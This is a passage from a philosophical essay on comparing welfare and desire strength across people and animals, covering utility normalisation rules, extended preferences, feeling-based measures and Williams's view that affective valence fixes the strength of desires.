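Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, defended adding up these scaled utilities. They started from a set of conditions that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all at once. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the part of it that stops society's ranking from responding to how intense people's preferences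 are. The only method that meets the weakened conditions is to scale each person's utilities by their range and add them up.

The drawback is that a person's scale depends on options nobody is offering. Theo values a year of travelling at 2. If we add the year to the list of possible summers, his month of travelling drops from 1 to 0.5. If Mara likes a year no better than a month, her month stays at 1. A charity with one month of travelling to give away was indifferent between them before, but must now give it to Mara.

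Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called range scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because irrelevant options affect it. They propose measuring each person's range only over outcomes where no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Theo puts a summer in hospital at −3, which would widen his ordinary range from 1 to 4. If everyone could stay at home instead, the hospital option is excluded and his range stays at 1. A year of travelling could still widen it, so their method excludes only some of the irrelevant options.

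### Other ways to equalise the scales

Amartya Sen objected that other rules treat people just as symmetrically. One such rule puts each person's worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of that person's options add up to 1. Matthew Adler has proposed another, which puts the worst option at 0 and a poverty level at 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer variance normalisation, which gives everyone's utilities the same spread:

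*v*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the person's average utility across the options, and *s* is the standard deviation of those utilities, the square root of their average squared distance from *m*. For Theo's three summers, *m* is 0.5 and *s* is √((0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3), or about 0.41.

The table shows how much each person gains by leaving home under the four rules, with the lake standing in for Adler's poverty level.

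| Rule | Mara, lake | Mara, travelling | Theo or Iris, lake | Theo or Iris, travelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 2.39 | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| Sum of utilities | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Worst option and poverty level | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A month of travelling is worth the same to Mara and Theo under the range rule, but more to Theo under the other three. A place at the lake is worth more to Mara under every rule except the last, where it is worth the same to both. Each rule gives Theo the same numbers as Iris, because each starts from choices. Under all four rules, the charity should help Iris.

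The argument for the variance rule is that it gives people an equal say. Suppose a group has to pick one of ten trips. Ben likes five of them equally and dislikes the other five equally, while Ada loves one and doesn't care which of the other nine she gets. The range rule counts each person's gain from their worst trip to their best as 1. But Ben has a preference between the two trips in 25 of the 45 possible pairs, and Ada in only nine, so his preferences affect far more of the group's ranking. The variance rule partly corrects this by counting the same gain as 3.3 for Ada and 2 for Ben. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues claim that no other method of this kind has as strong a case for giving everyone "equal say".

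Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against rescaling people's utilities for each decision. If only two options are available, range and variance scaling both give everyone who has a preference the same stake, so adding up utilities amounts to a majority vote. Majority votes can run in a circle, with *A* beating *B*, *B* beating *C* and *C* beating *A*. They therefore scale each person's utilities once, across all the choices that might arise. This avoids the circle but requires a view about which choices those are.

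Even then, the method has problems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly intend it for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh the theories against each other, which has the same mathematical form as comparing different agents' desires. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can lead such a person through a series of choices that every one of those theories ranks as worse than the opposite choices. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator on the variance project, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated by lying unless it lets one party dictate the result. For instance, Theo could improve his chance of a place at the lake by claiming to like it almost as much as travelling.

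### A finding about welfare or a rule of fairness

According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, critics of range scaling object that the best and worst options may not mean the same thing to different people. Luce and Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles for a dollar. If a dollar is the most either can win, the range rule counts it equally for both.

The objection is stronger in Iris's case, because we stipulated that she feels a tenth as much. If welfare depends on feeling, equal scales are wrong about her. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one prefers could disagree. Greaves and Lederman describe a "structuralist" version of that view, which compares people by where an outcome falls in each person's ranking. Theo would move up one place by going to the lake and Iris would move up two by travelling, so Iris would gain more. But suppose they could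 also spend a week in the mountains, which both rank between home and the lake. Theo would then move up two places and Iris three, and the ratio between their gains would fall from 2 to 1.5. It is hard to believe that adding a holiday nobody takes changes how much the lake benefits Theo.

Defenders of range scaling often answer that they treat everyone's best option as equivalent in social choice because they think this is fair, not because they mean it as a measurement. Similarly, election officials don't count a vote twice because the voter feels strongly. Fairness is a good reason for equal scales when the friends are choosing a trip to take together and each has the same right to a say. It is a weaker reason for a charity trying to do as much good as possible, because equal scales would lead it to help Iris a little while leaving Theo miserable.

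People who accept the appeal to fairness can still disagree about the rule. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber object that when utility is scaled from 0 to 1, a more risk-averse person may have priority over a less risk-averse one across most of the range in one pair of people but little of it in another. They propose giving everyone's utility the same level and slope at the poverty line, so that an extra dollar there counts the same for all. More cautious people then have priority over less cautious ones below the line, and the order reverses above it. Anyone below the line has priority over anyone above it. The rule still uses only choices, so it doesn't distinguish Theo from Iris.

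### A common unit of measurement

Luce and Raiffa complained that two people have no "outside thing" against which to compare their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply one. They look for a way of changing the options that works like adding some amount *t* of a good. If *φₜ*(*x*) is option *x* after the change, it provides a common unit when

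*uₛ*(*φₜ*(*x*)) = *uₛ*(*x*) + *t*

for every person *s*, every option *x* and every amount *t* that can be added. Money is the simplest case. If each person's utility is the number of dollars they have plus some value for their other possessions, an extra dollar adds 1 to everyone's utility, whatever else they own.

A shift in probability can also serve as the common unit. Suppose Mara, Theo and Iris will all take the same trip, and a lottery will decide which. We could define one unit as the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from home to travelling. Travelling is then 100 units above home for everyone, which is range scaling. Or we could move the percentage point from home to the lake. The lake is then 100 units above home for all three, but travelling is 143 units above home for Mara and 200 for Theo and Iris. A third option is to use a shift that raises the chances of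 everything except the worst outcome by the same proportion. Adding up utilities in that unit amounts to multiplying people's distances from their worst outcome.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, in a group with sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, every common unit is a fixed shift in probability, a proportional change of this kind, or a mixture of the two. They also show that a planner who compares only gains, and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must add up the utilities measured in the common unit.

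The theory assumes that utilities change smoothly as the options do. The unit has to be something everyone wants more of, and adding the same amount of it to two options must never change which one a person prefers. Some groups have no such unit. For example, if a fourth friend's preferences, including those over gambles, were the exact reverse of Theo's, no shift in probability would please them both.

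Whether the theory can assign Theo and Iris different ranges depends on what they are ranking. Caradonna and Raines prove that two utility functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by a constant. When the friends take one trip together, Theo and Iris have the same preferences over the same lotteries, so under the theory, his range can't be ten times hers.

The charity's options are different, because each one gives Theo one summer and Iris another. We could then define a unit as raising Theo's chance of travelling by one percentage point and Iris's by ten. This meets the formal conditions and makes his range 100 units and hers 10. A unit that raises each chance by one point also meets the conditions, but makes their ranges equal. Caradonna and Raines show when utilities can consistently be treated as sharing a unit. They accept that choosing between such units, as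 the charity must, takes further economic or ethical considerations, and they do not claim to measure what people feel.

### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's theorem left open how much each person's utility should count, and he hoped to settle this with extended preferences. Unlike an ordinary preference between two options for oneself, an extended preference is between being one person in one situation, with that person's tastes, and being another person in another situation, with the other person's tastes.

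Suppose we offer a spectator a choice between two coin tosses.

- In one, heads makes the spectator Theo at the lake and tails makes them Iris at home.
- In the other, heads makes them Theo at home and tails makes them Iris on her travels.

A spectator who ranks gambles by expected utility and prefers the toss with Theo at the lake must think that the lake adds more to Theo's life than travelling adds to Iris's. We can therefore use the method to compare gains as well as levels.

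Greaves and Lederman argue that it makes sense to ask Mara whether she would rather be Theo or Iris, even though she knows she is neither. They say that people often prefer things they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well. They also cite the philosopher John Perry's story of noticing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar before he realised that it was him. Believing "I am making a mess" differs from believing that some particular person is making one. Mara can likewise have a preference about who she is without imagining a world in which she and Theo are one person.

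Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that we can always put ourselves in another person's shoes, because the other person may have features we couldn't acquire without becoming someone else. Instead of this kind of empathy, he asks spectators for sympathy, an attitude of care and concern. Greaves and Lederman object that Adler's spectators really hold beliefs about who is better off. If so, their rankings can't explain what makes one person better off than another.

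Harsanyi also needed everyone to have the same extended preferences. He argued that differences in taste have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that people would agree if the description of each life included these causes. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from John Broome. Olga values learning over money, and would rather have an academic's life, tastes and upbringing than a banker's. Neil values money over learning and would rather have the banker's. Their own upbringings still affect how they rank the two lives, even when the descriptions include the tastes and upbringing that go with each life.

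For Theo and Iris, the spectator's choice depends on what the spectator already thinks makes a life go well. A spectator who cares about feeling will choose the toss that puts Theo at the lake, while one who cares about people getting their first choice may prefer the toss in which Iris travels.

### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Adler accepts that spectators will differ and draws on many of them. Greaves and Lederman argue that anyone who does this while keeping the preference theory of welfare faces three bad options. One is to require only that people be informed and consistent. Olga may then think so little of a banker's values that, even if she had to be Neil and hold those values, she would rather be an academic. That conflicts with Neil's own preference, which, on the preference theory, determines what is better for him.

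Suppose also that everyone would rather be Neil than Olga if both were academics, and Olga than Neil if both were bankers.

1. Being Neil as an academic is better than being Olga as an academic, because everyone prefers it.
2. Being Olga as an academic is better than being Olga as a banker, because Olga prefers it.
3. Being Olga as a banker is better than being Neil as a banker, because everyone prefers it.
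4. Being Neil as a banker is better than being Neil as an academic, because Neil prefers it.

The ranking is circular. We can prevent this by ruling out views like Olga's about how Neil's life should go, but we would need a reason to call them irrational.

Another option is to assume that whenever one life is better than another, a fully informed and rational person prefers it. Everyone must then accept Neil's ranking of his own possible lives. But if rational people can still disagree when comparing different people's lives, any such disagreement means that neither life is better. If even one person considers education a curse, a life with more education might not be better than someone else's otherwise similar life. In a population the size of a country, hardly anyone's life would be better than anyone else's. The charity would have no answer about Theo and Iris if there were even one spectator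 on each side.

The last option is to say that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, so all rational people agree. The account is then circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they count as rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if their mathematical beliefs are true.

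The trilemma is a problem for using extended preferences to explain what welfare comparisons consist in. We could still consult spectators for evidence about these comparisons if something else made the comparisons true. Greaves and Lederman suggest that this might be the strengths of people's desires, which we can simply compare. We talk this way when we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than a second child does. On this view, Iris's desire to travel may be weaker than Theo's, even though they would accept the same gambles. But we then need a way to measure how strong each desire is.

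### Scales based on feeling

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest differences a person can notice and giving each the same value, whoever notices it. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa revived the idea in 2015. Suppose Theo can notice 40 steps of feeling between home and travelling. If Iris's smallest noticeable step is as intense as his, she can notice only four. The lake is then worth 20 steps to Theo and travelling is worth four to Iris, so the charity should help Theo.

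But Iris may be good at noticing slight changes in her weak feelings. If she can also distinguish 40 steps, travelling is worth 40 steps to her, and she comes first again. The method works only if a just-noticeable step is the same difference in intensity for everyone, and we have no independent way to check that. A wine taster can notice differences that other people miss without enjoying wine more than they do.

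Another approach measures how strongly a desire pulls on a person's attention. The hungrier someone is, for example, the harder it is to think about anything but food. Psychologists call this pull motivational salience. We could give Theo and Iris a demanding task and see how often thoughts of travelling interrupt them. This would measure desire rather than pleasure, and it wouldn't depend on how they use words like "strongly".

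But each person's attention has its own range. If Iris's strongest desire takes up all of her attention and Theo's takes up all of his, comparing shares of attention would be range scaling in another form. We might instead compare the total amount of experience each person can attend to, but it isn't clear that someone with a richer stream of experience has more intense desires. Things we don't want or fear much can also draw our attention, as when a dripping tap is harder to ignore than a lifelong ambition.

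Self-reports are easier to collect. Surveys commonly ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers as if each point meant the same for everyone. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, point out that researchers rarely justify this assumption. Defenders of the practice argue that people can guess each other's scores fairly accurately, which suggests that they use the scale in similar ways. But accurate guesses don't establish that a score feels the same to everyone, because Theo could learn to predict that Iris will answer 8 without knowing how an 8 feels to her.

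Cooper and colleagues tried to allow for differences in how people use the scale. They asked 300 people in the UK to rate the lives of five imaginary characters, from someone who loves their job, family and sport to someone too ill to work or see friends. Participants had to rate each life from the character's point of view, not by their own tastes. If Theo gives a character 8 and Iris gives the same one 6, we can correct for her stricter use of the numbers.

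This can catch a difference in how people read the numbers, but it may miss a difference in how much they feel. As we have seen, people stretch a rating scale to fit whatever they have in mind. Iris could imagine the happiest character feeling as she does at her best, while Theo imagines the character feeling as he does at his. Both would then answer 10, and their answers wouldn't show any difference in how much they feel at their best.

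Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, we still wouldn't know how to add up their answers. Cooper and colleagues also asked participants to choose between certain and uncertain life situations. Most were risk-averse about life satisfaction, and they were more averse to inequality in society's life satisfaction than to risk in their own. A one-point gain may therefore count for more near the bottom of the scale, but these choices could reflect people's attitudes to risk and fairness rather than how much better each point feels.

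Each of these measures can fail in its own way, so they are more convincing together. If Iris reports weaker feelings than Theo, is easier to distract from thoughts of travelling and notices fewer changes in her mood, the simplest explanation is that she feels less. It would be much harder to establish that Theo feels exactly ten times as much as she does.

### Comparing animals

The same problem is harder for animals, which can't report how they feel. Researchers call the distance between the worst and the best that an animal's life can be for it at a given time its "welfare range". Scaling every species' welfare from 0 to 1 would give a hen, a bee and a person equal ranges. This is very hard to believe as a finding about all animals, though it may be defensible as a rule for dividing influence among friends.

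The feeling-based methods need adapting for animals. A researcher can train a pigeon to peck when a light becomes slightly brighter, but this counts differences in brightness, not in pleasure. Measuring attention is more promising, because we can see whether an injured animal keeps returning to its wound when food is nearby. But an animal's pain might fill its whole attention and still be milder than ours, so the comparison between species remains uncertain.

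Another idea is to use physical size, for instance by counting the neurons active when an animal feels pain. But a brain state's effects seem to matter more than the number of cells that produce them. If a smaller brain could produce a pain with the same effects on attention, learning and choice, the number of cells alone would be a poor reason to call the pain weaker. We could also look for abilities that seem connected with feeling, such as learning to avoid danger or giving up food to escape pain. These may show that an animal has feelings, but not how intense they are.

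Animals may also differ from us in the kinds of feeling they have. Theo and Iris have the same kinds, so a single factor of ten converts one scale into the other. A hen may be incapable of regret or of dread about next year, and some animals may have feelings that people lack. Lacking an emotion doesn't necessarily narrow the range from an animal's worst feeling to its best. If physical pain is the worst feeling for both hens and people, lacking regret doesn't raise the bottom of the hen's range. Lacking a feeling can even make an experience worse. An animal that can't think about tomorrow can't take comfort, as a patient can, in the thought that its pain will end then.

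The estimates can change which option produces the larger gain. Suppose the charity can either send Theo to the lake, a gain of half his range, or take 12 hens from their worst condition to their best. If a hen's range is a tenth of Theo's, the hens gain a total of 1.2 times Theo's range, while he gains 0.5. If it is a hundredth, they gain only 0.12. A welfare range is the most that can be at stake for an individual, and an actual change may be smaller. If a better cage moved each hen only a fifth of the way from worst to best, the hens' totals would be a fifth as large.

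Averaging over our uncertainty brings back the problem of the unit. Suppose a hen's range is equally likely to be a tenth of Theo's or equal to it. If we set his range at 1, hers averages 0.55. If we set hers at 1, his averages 5.5, which makes hers about 0.18 of his. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so to choose between the results we have to decide whose range to hold fixed, and the ratios between species don't determine which to choose.

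### Would intense feelers take everything?

Measuring by felt intensity has a drawback that equal scales avoid. If Theo gains ten times as much from every summer as Iris does, a charity that adds up welfare will keep sending him on holiday instead of her. Robert Nozick imagined the extreme case, a "utility monster" that gains so much from everything it consumes that everyone else should give up what they have to feed it.

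One reply is that people gain less and less from having more of the same thing. Suppose Theo's first month of travelling is worth 1 to him and each further month is worth half as much as the one before. His fourth month adds 0.125 and his fifth would add 0.0625. Iris's first month would add 0.1, so she should get it before he gets a fifth. This limits how much an ordinary person with intense feelings can claim, though Theo still gets four months before Iris gets one. The reply doesn't work against Nozick's monster, an imagined being whose gains never shrink enough for anyone else's to exceed them.

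We could also give priority to those who are worse off. The effect depends on where Iris's narrow range lies within Theo's. Suppose it runs from 0.45 to 0.55 on his scale. When both are at home, Theo is at 0, far worse off than Iris, so this priority supports helping him first. Once he is at the lake, he is at 0.5 and Iris is at 0.45, so someone who always helps the worst off would now help Iris. A milder priority might still favour Theo. If we value each person's welfare by its square root, moving Theo on to travelling adds 0.29 and sending Iris travelling adds only 0.07.

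Theo seems less greedy if we replace holidays with pain. Suppose he has an agonising headache and Iris has a slight one, and we have one pill that would either halve his pain or remove hers. Few people would give it to Iris on the grounds that it would take her from her worst state to her best. People who feel things intensely often have more to lose as well as more to enjoy, and when they are suffering, we would normally call it compassion to give them extra weight.

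Equal scales also produce a strange result when someone's feelings are very faint. Suppose Iris's feelings fade from a tenth of Theo's to a millionth, while her choices stay the same. Range normalisation still counts the distance from her worst outcome to her best as 1, so on this method the charity should still help her before Theo. This would be true even if her feelings disappeared, leaving her like a philosophical Vulcan. Someone who thinks that Vulcans have welfare may accept this, but anyone who thinks that welfare requires feeling would have to say that the charity was passing over Theo's misery to help someone who could gain nothing.

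## Can feelings settle how strongly an agent desires something?

Theo and Iris accept the same gambles, so if her desire to travel is weaker than his, something other than their choices must make it weaker. Greaves and Lederman raised the possibility that we can simply compare the strengths of people's desires. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) argues that feelings help determine how strong a desire is. He aims to explain what makes it true that one person wants something more than another does, not to offer a way to measure desires.

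### Radical interpretation

Williams starts from radical interpretation, a view he developed from the work of the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, an agent's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the most sense of how it is disposed to act, given its evidence. In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz illustrates the view with Sally, an early human without language, who dodges a rock thrown by an enemy. We would naturally say that she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants it to miss. But she would also have moved if she believed it was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would magically bring it back. On radical interpretation, this alternative is wrong because it makes Sally wildly irrational for no reason.

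An interpretation can make someone coherent, so that her actions suit her beliefs and desires. It can also make her reasonable, so that she believes and wants what she has good reason to. Williams calls these structural and substantive rationality.

If an interpretation only had to be coherent with a person's choices, the zero and unit of that person's utilities would be arbitrary, as they are in the lottery method. We could add the same amount to every utility, which Williams calls a boost, or multiply every utility by the same positive number, which he calls an expansion. We could also boost Mara's utilities without boosting Theo's, so there would be no fact about which of them wants a walk more.

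Some philosophers and economists accept that conclusion. Williams thinks it conflicts with how we make everyday decisions. If two friends are choosing between a walk and a run together, and one strongly prefers walking while the other slightly prefers running, they have a reason to walk.

### Bob and Bob*

Williams builds up to his main example in stages. At the start of the week, Ann hates walking and hates running slightly less. Her mood darkens until she hates company, work and nearly everything else about as much. Her counterpart, Ann*, loves walking and running from the start, and her mood brightens until she loves nearly everything else about as much. By Friday, their preferences have the same pattern, and both would rather run than watch television. Running is the least bad option for Ann and the most delightful for Ann*. Their behavior still differs, because Ann would say she likes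 television less than she used to, and Ann* would say she likes it more.

Williams removes this difference by introducing Bob, who starts the week with the desires Ann has on Friday, and Bob*, who starts it with those of Ann*. Their lives are otherwise as similar as possible. Bob's desires could be −7 for running, −8 for walking and −9 for television, and those of Bob* could be 9, 8 and 7. Each number is 16 higher for Bob*, so the two men make the same choices. Both find a walk as good as a coin toss between running and television. Range normalisation would also give them the same numbers: 1 for running, 0.5 for walking and 0 for television.

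The shift has to cover every option, including dreamless sleep. If Bob would rather be unconscious than do anything he hates, and Bob* wouldn't, their choices would differ. So we have to imagine that Bob hates the prospect of sleep too.

### Why reasonable desires are not enough

Requiring desires to be reasonable would narrow the interpretations. Many philosophers think that some things, such as a saucer of mud, aren't worth wanting for their own sake. The difference in strength between two desires can also be unreasonable. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white bread, but it would be irrational for that preference to be as strong as the preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death.

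If facts about value include how good or bad things are, and not just which are better, they can settle both the zero and the unit of the scale of desire. Suppose a walk would be somewhat bad for Ann. Then an interpretation on which she is averse to the walk is better than one that shifts all her desires upwards until she wants it.

But this requirement leads to the wrong conclusion about Bob and Bob*. They see and hear the same things, and their choices have the same results, so they seem to have the same reasons for wanting things. Suppose, as Williams does for the sake of argument, that Bob's desires are exactly as strong as they should be. Then −7, −8 and −9 are also the most reasonable strengths for the desires of Bob*, and they fit his choices, so we would have to conclude that Bob* hates running.

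### Adding affective valence

Bob and Bob* still differ because Bob finds nearly everything unpleasant and Bob* finds nearly everything pleasant. Williams therefore adds affective valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of experience, to the facts an interpretation must fit. He follows Eden Lin in treating valence as a feeling that accompanies a sensation or thought. Two people eating hot chilli can have the same sensation even if only one finds it pleasant. Valence can also attach to a belief that someone isn't currently thinking about. For example, a man who believes he is a failure may feel bad whenever the belief comes to mind.

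If valence is to explain desire, it can't itself depend on desire. Williams argues that valence can guide behaviour on its own. For example, someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate and decides to save the rest may absent-mindedly eat another soon afterwards.

Desire-based theories of affect reverse this explanation. One version might be that pain is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. We would then have to know how strong people's desires were before we could say how unpleasant their experiences were, so Williams's explanation would be circular. In *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, Kinakin describes desire-based theories as very popular, but argues that they are incompatible with another popular view, that what an experience is like depends on what it represents.

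### Pautz's principle

Pautz suggested in his review that affective experiences might give people reasons to desire things to varying degrees, just as visual experiences give them reasons to believe things. Pautz (2021) adds in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* that this would explain why someone in horrible pain tends to want it to stop, because pain by its nature provides a reason for that desire and desires by their nature tend to fit a person's reasons.

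Williams takes the suggestion to be that if people feel pleasure in something, they have a reason to want it for its own sake, with a strength that matches the pleasure. The pleasure Bob* takes in running would then give him a reason to want to run, and Bob's displeasure in running would give him a reason to be averse to it.

But Williams thinks this principle is false. Many people feel bad when they hear honest feedback on their work, even though they want it. They should let the feeling pass rather than want the feedback less. And someone who enjoys other people's suffering has no reason to want them to suffer. Even if the principle were true, Bob and Bob* might share other reasons that outweighed the ones their feelings gave them.

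Pautz's example of pain depends only on a weaker principle about feelings themselves, that people have a reason to want unpleasant ones to stop. Williams finds this plausible, but denies that a feeling gives people a reason to want or avoid whatever it accompanies. He thinks the weaker principle wouldn't distinguish Bob from Bob*.

### Williams's principle

Williams proposes instead that a person's feelings and desires ought to match. It is irrational to attach a valence of a certain sign and strength to the belief that something is so without having an intrinsic desire for it of the same sign and strength. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and a negative one is an aversion. A person can remove a mismatch by changing either the feeling or the desire. For example, someone who enjoys another person's suffering should stop enjoying it.

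Williams supports the principle with Shelly Kagan's view that a person's well-being consists in enjoying what is good. If we should enjoy what is good and also desire it, then a feeling that doesn't match a desire is a sign that something has gone wrong. But Kagan doesn't think that enjoying a good thing too much reduces well-being, so his view doesn't support an exact match between feeling and desire. Williams accepts that the details need more work.

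The principle applies only to intrinsic desires because news can be welcome for what it indicates. Suppose a monarch loves a general but loves the kingdom more, and knows that the kingdom will survive only if the general dies. News of the general's death is good news overall, and an observer who relied on the monarch's choices would give the death a high utility. Williams's principle leads us to expect the monarch to feel sad about the death and glad that the kingdom is safe.

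We can now compare the possible interpretations of Bob and Bob*.

| | Fits his choices? | Matches his feelings? | Makes his desires reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob hates running (−7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob* hates running (−7) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bob* loves running (9) | Yes | Yes | No |

Bob's case is easy, but for Bob* we have to choose between desires that match his feelings and desires that are reasonable. Williams treats the match with feelings as part of coherence and gives coherence priority, so he concludes that Bob* loves running. Williams allows, however, that a small loss of coherence might be worth a large gain in reasonableness.

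The result depends on this priority. Someone who cared more about reasonableness could say that Bob* hates running and that his feelings are mistaken, just as we say that a person who wants honest feedback has the wrong feeling about it. Williams can reply that a single misplaced feeling is common, but that it would be much stranger for a man to hate everything he did while getting pleasure from all of it.

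### Shifting desires and stretching the gaps

For a charity, it matters whether people's desires differ by a shift, as Bob's and Bob*'s do, or by a stretch. Suppose that a person's welfare equals the strength of their desire for their situation. The charity can either let one of the two men run instead of watching television, or raise Theo from 0 to 3 on the same scale. In the last row of the table, the gaps between Bob*'s desires are ten times as wide, with walking still at 8, but his choices are the same.

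| | Television | Running | Gain | Who gains more? | Who is worse off at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −9 | −7 | 2 | Theo | Bob |
| Bob* | 7 | 9 | 2 | Theo | Theo |
| Bob* with wider gaps | −2 | 18 | 20 | Bob* | Bob* |

A utilitarian compares gains, so she helps Theo whether the other man is Bob or Bob*. The shift adds 16 to the total under both of the charity's options, so their ranking stays the same. But someone who always helps the worse off would help Bob over Theo, and Theo over Bob*. The stretch changes both decisions because it increases the man's gain and lowers his starting point.

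A shift makes no difference to the utilitarian only if the same people exist under every option. If the charity's decision determined whether one of these men existed, and he would spend his life running, adding Bob would lower the total by 7 and adding Bob* would raise it by 9.

The case of Bob and Bob* therefore tests only part of what a utilitarian needs. She has to compare gaps, as with Theo and Iris. Williams's principle applies to gaps too, because it requires desires to match feelings in strength as well as sign. If Iris's feelings span a tenth of the range of Theo's, her desires should span a tenth of the range of his. But measuring how intense their feelings are would be as hard as before.

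### When feelings don't match concerns

Williams considers a woman who devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change. She would never campaign against people who jump queues, but she feels far angrier when someone cuts in front of her than when she thinks about the climate.

Part of the explanation is that feelings vary in arousal as well as valence. In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's model, anxiety and depression are both unpleasant, but anxiety is high in arousal and depression is low. Williams suggests that someone pushing into a queue calls for an immediate response, so it arouses us more than a distant disaster.

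But suppose the thought of climate change also isn't much more unpleasant to her than the queue-jumper. Williams concludes that she is somewhat irrational. People often lack the emotional range to respond fully to abstract tragedies, and many do little to prevent them. This woman has corrected her motivation but not her feelings. The principle is about how feelings and desires ought to be related, so a mismatch isn't a counterexample to it.

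The mismatch still makes it hard to say how strong her desires are. Suppose the queue-jumper feels like −1 to her and climate change like −4, but her choices show that she is 10,000 times more averse to climate change. If her feeling about the queue-jumper matches the strength of her aversion, her aversion to climate change is −10,000. If her feeling about climate change matches instead, that aversion is −4, and her aversion to queue-jumping is only −0.0004. All her desires are 2,500 times stronger on the first interpretation than on the second.

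Each interpretation leaves one mismatch, and the principle doesn't determine which is worse. We might trust her feelings about everyday things because there are more of them, or appeal to how averse a reasonable person would be to queue-jumping. Williams expects considerations of reasonableness to settle some unclear cases, and accepts that the account must still be shown to work in more ordinary ones.

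He gives a better answer about someone who strongly wants to relieve intense suffering but feels little joy when she does. The person she has helped is still suffering, though less than before, so it is appropriate for her to feel bad about that. She can also take pleasure in having made a difference.

Moods raise a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) observes that someone may be less inclined to help a child when he feels low, although he doesn't seem to care less about her welfare. When Ann's mood darkens, she might likewise enjoy company less but want it as much as before. Williams, however, stipulates that her desires change. In an actual case, an interpretation must also fit the person's choices and other feelings, so a low mood that lasts an afternoon needn't change what they want. It is harder to say what to conclude if the mood lasts for years.

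### Different emotional repertoires

Williams assumes that everyone's feelings belong to the same space of valence and arousal, as colour experiences might all belong to the same space of colours. He doesn't need to assume that everyone has feelings in every part of that space. Iris's feelings, for example, could all fall in a small region near the middle.

People and animals may also have different kinds of feeling or different ranges of intensity. A hen that can't feel regret could still fit into Williams's space, because the comparison depends on how pleasant or unpleasant its feelings are, not on which emotions it has. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, suggests that valence is a single natural kind found in pains, pleasures, emotions and moods. If so, the comparison makes sense at least for creatures whose feelings have valence.

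A limit on how intensely someone can feel causes more trouble. Suppose that Iris feels as bad as Theo does about losing a pen (−0.5), but can't feel anything worse than −1. A bereavement feels like −10 to him and −1 to her, but their choices show that both consider it 20 times as bad as losing a pen. If we match her desires to her feelings about the pen, her aversion to bereavement is −10. If we match them to her feelings about bereavement, it is −1, and her aversion to losing the pen is only −0.05. She may want to avoid bereavement as much as Theo does, or only a tenth as much.

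A creature might also have feelings that attract or repel it but lie outside our space of feelings. We couldn't call such a feeling more or less pleasant than one of ours, so Williams's principle wouldn't let us compare the corresponding desires. We would have to rely on the creature's choices and on what it had reason to want.

### An agent without valence

A philosophical Vulcan acts on its goals without feeling pleasure or pain, so it has no valence for its desires to match. Williams's principle, as he states it, rules out feelings without matching desires but not desires without feelings, so a Vulcan never violates it. On this reading, a Vulcan's choices and reasons would determine how strong its desires are. If science is very important, a Vulcan physicist may want to do science as much as a human physicist does.

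But Williams also applies the principle in the other direction. He thinks that someone who wants to know something for its own sake, and realises that they don't know it, violates the principle unless that realisation feels unpleasant. If intrinsic desires also require matching feelings, all of a Vulcan's intrinsic desires are irrational. We could reduce the mismatch by interpreting them as weaker. If strengths of 1 and 2 for two discoveries fit the Vulcan's choices, so do 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.01 and 0.02. Lower strengths always match its lack of feeling better, but strengths of zero wouldn't explain why it prefers one discovery to the other, so there would be no best interpretation.

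We could avoid this by counting mismatches regardless of their size. Shrinking the desires would then bring no benefit, and we could again ask which strengths were reasonable. But the strength of the Vulcan's desires would still depend on how we chose to score mismatches.

Similar questions arise about people whose feelings are temporarily blunted. Burdman, in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, describes a depressed friend who can't feel real joy at your promotion but still wants you to do well. It is easier to accept that the friend has this desire if desires don't always require matching feelings. A defender of the stricter principle could point out that the friend, unlike a Vulcan, may have felt such joy before and would feel it again after recovering.

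Vulcans would be very unlike us. *Pleasure and Desire* describes valence as having a "near-ubiquitous role" in decision making, and Carruthers suggests that it helps to motivate every kind of intentional action. If Carruthers is right about people, we have no experience of agents who act without valence.

### Strength as power over attention

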